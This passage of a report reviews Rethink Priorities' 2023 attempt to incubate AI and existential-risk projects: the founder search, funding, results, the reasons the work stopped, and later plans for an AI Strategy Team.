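A systematic search still has advantages over asking a few well-connected people. It brings in ideas from outside their circle, and it makes scorers state where they disagree. One user of a weighted factor model, responding to the beginner's guide *Prioritisation*, found that some scores rested on "vibes" and so did more research into those options. That person was choosing a career and could research each option, but the team had far too many ideas to do the same.

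Charity Entrepreneurship, the charity incubator, faced a similar lack of data when it looked for health security projects. It says it looked for ideas supported by several kinds of evidence, including past pandemics, expert opinion, case studies, forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates. Rethink Priorities' team relied mainly on quick ratings and a few expert reviews. The team's experience is therefore stronger evidence against scoring ideas before learning about them than against searching systematically.

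## Finding founders, the results and the end of the incubation work

### The search for founders

The team took four ideas to founder search in 2023, but it ran a full, formal search for only one, a programme to help university students enter careers in US AI policy. In its call for founders, Rethink Priorities (2023) argued that there was already a fairly clear career path into technical AI safety research, and increasingly into AI governance research, but much less guidance for people who wanted to work for Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank. The founders might run policy competitions or retreats, or put students in touch with mentors.

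Applications closed on 25 September 2023. Rethink Priorities wanted one full-time founder or two part-time co-founders, and offered a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax for full-time work. It guaranteed seed money for a pilot, along with research help, operational support and introductions to funders. An advisory committee would oversee strategy and spending while Rethink Priorities was involved. Rethink Priorities would not employ the founders, who would have to raise money for anything after the pilot.

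In June, Buhl and Kraprayoon had written that they would encourage only a small number of well-placed people to try this idea. The call was open to applicants in most countries, so Rethink Priorities had to find such people through its selection process. Familiarity with US policy was desirable but not essential. The essential requirements were more general, such as motivation to reduce extreme risks from AI, critical thinking, and willingness to continue if the pilot succeeded. Snodin later wrote that few candidates had the most useful skills, including substantial knowledge of US policy careers.

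### The founders and their funding

Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who had not worked together before. According to the funding application, Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, Joseph had founded a university-based charity, Music Matters, that raised $300,000 in three years. Saxena had a doctorate in law and a background in climate and nuclear law, and had headed legal affairs and partnerships at a software start-up. The application mentions no previous job in US policy for either of them. They were to start in January 2024 and spend four to six months designing and running a pilot.

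Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 for their salaries and support for up to four months. It hoped to recover this from another funder and was asking Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries for six months. Araujo gave a further $25,000 through Manifund for pilot event costs such as a venue and contractors.

Araujo disclosed a conflict of interest. The idea came from his former team, his new employer's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, and he had written the application and would help govern the project. He pointed out that the founders would own the project's intellectual property, and that Rethink Priorities could not spend the grant on anything else.

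He gave several reasons for the grant. Other funders could not decide before January, and he knew of no other project in the field that had used a formal hiring process to find founders and pair them up, so the attempt would be informative even if it failed. He also saw his own role as an advantage, because he could steer the project more closely than most grants. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund. The sum was small and the conflict of interest was public, but a donation from one of the people who developed the idea is weak evidence of what outside funders thought of it.

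### What became of the project

Neither Rethink Priorities nor the founders appear to have published results from the pilot. The project probably became the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works on AI law and policy, though the evidence is indirect. Rethink Priorities is Vista's fiscal sponsor, and Davis (2025), in Rethink Priorities' review of its 2025 results, names Saxena as Vista's co-director.

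If Vista is the same project, it has lasted beyond the pilot. It funded two research assistants to law professors in autumn 2024 and supported seven research fellows in autumn 2025, according to a copy of its fellowship page in the funding directory Granted AI. Davis reports that it also ran a workshop and two online courses in 2025, with 85 participants in the courses. In April 2026 it led a two-day simulation on AI and national security for law students and faculty, described in Drexel Kline School of Law's *Photos* (2026). That month it also advertised for a head of operations in the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026).

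Vista focuses more on law than the 2023 call did, which was about preparing students for policy jobs in general. Davis writes that its courses made participants more likely to pursue a career in AI policy, but gives no figures or method, and it is unclear how many have gone on to work in government. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $846,265 to Vista for operations and field building. This is better evidence of outside confidence than Araujo's donation, since it came from a large funder that had not developed the idea.

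### The results for 2023

Snodin published his review in December, before the founders had started work. It covers 1 April to 1 December. The team began with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four and ended with one founding team.

He estimates the labour at about 2.5 FTE-years, which matches his other figures. Three people worked for eight months and Araujo for about seven, a total of 31 months, or 2.6 FTE-years. About 0.4 FTE-years of that went to running a separate AI advocacy project, leaving 2.2. The Special Projects team contributed roughly one person for four months, bringing the total to 2.5.

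The advocacy project grew out of the team's incubation research, and the team had run it since June. Snodin counts it as the year's other major result and believes it had a positive effect. He does not name it or describe what it achieved, so outsiders cannot check his assessment.

From these inputs, Snodin estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch about two projects a year:

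1 launch ÷ 2.5 FTE-years = 0.4 launches per FTE-year

0.4 × 5 FTE = 2 launches per year

He calls the estimate very rough, and it extrapolates from one launch that had not quite happened. If the founders had withdrawn in December, the same method would have given zero. Including the advocacy project and its labour gives about 3.4 launches a year. Even if launches occur at random around a steady average, a single launch is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average anywhere from one every 20 years to 11 a year. The estimate also treats all launches as equal, although a small pilot and a lasting organisation differ greatly in value.

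Snodin does not give a total cost for the launch. At the General Longtermism team's 2022 rate of roughly $13,000 per FTE-month, 2.5 FTE-years would cost about $390,000, and the $65,000 he reports as the new project's starting money brings the total to about $455,000. In its summary of the year, Rethink Priorities (2023) puts existential security at 10% of its expected spending of $11.4 million, or about $1.1 million. That larger figure covers the team's work for the whole year, a share of the operations staff and presumably Zhang's separate research.

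The team had set itself four targets in May:

| Target | Position in mid-December |
|---|---|
| Five project memos by the end of June | Behind or given lower priority; Snodin gives no count |
| One piece of strategic clarity research by the end of October | Dropped from the plan in June |
| One promising project launched by the end of October | Founders due to start in early January |
| 11 public research outputs or project ideas by the end of the year | A list of 20 ideas and one full proposal published, with another proposal planned |

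The team would easily have met the last target if each idea on the list counted separately. Snodin writes that the team was behind on or had deprioritized every goal except the launch, so he presumably counted the list as a single output.

Most of the planned experiments did not happen either. The project-first work led to the launch, but the team never employed a founder in residence or seriously tried to find promising founders and build projects around them. Snodin considered the original goals quite ambitious. He saw the slow progress as only a small to moderate reason to doubt that the team could do this kind of incubation, and he gave other reasons for stopping.

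### Why the team stopped

The team would no longer default to developing ideas and looking for outside founders. It would consider other ways to support important projects, such as running them inside Rethink Priorities, while it decided what to do next. Snodin gave three main reasons.

**Snodin found it much harder than he had expected to raise money for more incubation**, even allowing for the losses of 2022. Funders set a higher standard and took longer to decide, though the team had not tried every possible source. In July, Rethink Priorities had said that the team had managers with time to supervise new staff but no money to hire them. It was seeking $2.5 million for the team through the end of 2024, more than twice what it spent on existential security in 2023.

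The shortage also weakened the case for incubation. New projects are less valuable when they must compete with existing ones for limited funds, and a small project can run out of money while it waits months for a funding decision. The team could not offer founders much financial security or hire people with more experience of starting organisations.

The funders Snodin spoke to also had doubts about incubation. They were unsure whether the field needed more projects or needed to make existing ones work better, and they suspected that founders might do better with their own ideas. They were not convinced that this team had the right experience, particularly for finding exceptional founders. Snodin adds that the funders did not feel they had thought deeply about the value of incubation, but their doubts about the team resembled the earlier warning from Kagan, Leung and Clifford about broad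 incubators run by generalists.

**AI projects were hard for this team to incubate.** They rarely involved a product or gave quick feedback, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also had to be strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks, because a badly run project could easily do harm. These requirements ruled out many of the entrepreneurs the team had first hoped to recruit, who had started companies but knew little about effective altruism.

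Other ideas did not need a founder. A new research agenda, for example, might only need an existing organisation to take it up. One reader agreed in the comments, arguing that larger think tanks already had the staff, money and reputation that a new group would have to build. This objection is more basic than the shortage of money, because a better-funded incubator would still be the wrong tool for such projects.

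**The pool of founders seemed weaker than expected.** The policy project had few strong candidates, and sources such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had fewer compelling people to suggest than Snodin had hoped.

He was especially unsure about this last point, with good reason. The team had run one full search, for a project that required unusual knowledge, and had guaranteed support only for a pilot, which may have deterred experienced people with secure jobs. Several promising founders who already worked on existential risk also asked the team for help unprompted. The team did little for them, so it did not learn whether supporting people with their own ideas would have worked better.

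### What Snodin thought was still worth trying

Snodin did not conclude that incubation could not work. When a reader asked how many good ideas were left, he replied that there could be many great new projects if each had a well-suited founding team and support, though he warned that such teams might be rare. He listed five approaches that his team had not tried:

- reaching out to conventional entrepreneurs and trying to bridge the cultural gap between them and effective altruists
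- training a group of potential founders together, as Charity Entrepreneurship does, so that they can test how well they work with one another
- putting a lot of effort into persuading a few particularly promising people to take on an idea
- making a serious attempt at founder-first work
- employing founders in residence, as the team had planned in May

Only the first of these conflicts much with his account of what went wrong, because he had found that AI projects were a poor fit for conventional entrepreneurs. The others put more effort into the founders, but they would cost money that the team had struggled to raise.

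He advised most people considering starting an incubator to start something else first. A track record would help them judge projects, attract founders and persuade funders. His ideal team would also have expertise and contacts in its chosen field, good access to money, and enough conviction to withstand a lot of scepticism. He did not think all of this was essential, but his own team had lacked much of it.

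### Where the staff went

Snodin stepped back from his role at the same time, but wrote that this had not caused the change of direction. Before the policy project began, Araujo and Kraprayoon had joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Rethink Priorities had launched from its AI Governance and Strategy team. Both continued to advise Joseph and Saxena from their new posts, Araujo as a research manager.

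The Existential Security team soon disappeared from Rethink Priorities' staff list. A reader noticed this and asked in the comments on the 2023 summary whether the organisation was leaving the field. Rethink Priorities replied that former members of its two longtermist teams were now working "under a new banner", presumably the institute. It said it was continuing its own work on AI and existential risk through its Worldview Investigations team, which studies how to compare different causes, and through Special Projects.

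Open Philanthropy (2024) still included Existential Security among the programmes covered by a $2.1 million grant to Rethink Priorities, but did not say how much was for each. By April 2026, Rethink Priorities' staff page listed none of the five people who had been on the team in mid-2023. The institute was due to become fully independent that year.

### Better funding and a new AI Strategy Team

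Snodin predicted in December 2023 that funding for AI projects would improve significantly in one to two years. He was right about the total amount. Open Philanthropy (2025) reported that its grants for technical AI safety grew from $40 million in 2024 to a projected $130 million or more in 2025. The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, its highest total so far.

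There is less evidence that it became easier to fund an incubator. Grants for technical research do not necessarily help a group that wants to start policy organisations. But by 2026 Coefficient Giving had its own team to advance neglected projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon. This suggests that the field's largest funder had come to see some value in creating new projects, though it may prefer to do the work itself.

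Rethink Priorities also decided to try again, and in November 2025 Davis announced plans for an AI Strategy Team that would study gaps in the field and support or incubate projects to fill them. Possible subjects included monitoring risks and sharing information between AI labs. The team had $15,000 at the end of September. Davis wanted $270,000 to pay two researchers for a year, or $525,000 for a team of four that might incubate new initiatives. Even the larger sum was about a fifth of what Rethink Priorities had sought for the Existential Security team in 2023.

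Kieran Greig invited people to express interest in analyst posts on 20 November 2025 and advertised for a team leader on 28 January 2026, both in *kierangreig's Quick takes* (2025). The leader would earn $120,000 to $200,000 a year and work with Special Projects to assess and incubate new AI projects, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*. Applicants needed experience of strategic research on AI or a related area of technology policy, while familiarity with incubation was only an advantage.

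This plan follows some of Snodin's advice, since the team would consult specialists and study the field before choosing projects, but it does less to meet his call for people who have started organisations. Applications for the leader's post closed on 8 February, but in April the staff page listed nobody with an AI strategy title. It is unclear whether Rethink Priorities has since filled the post or begun any incubation.
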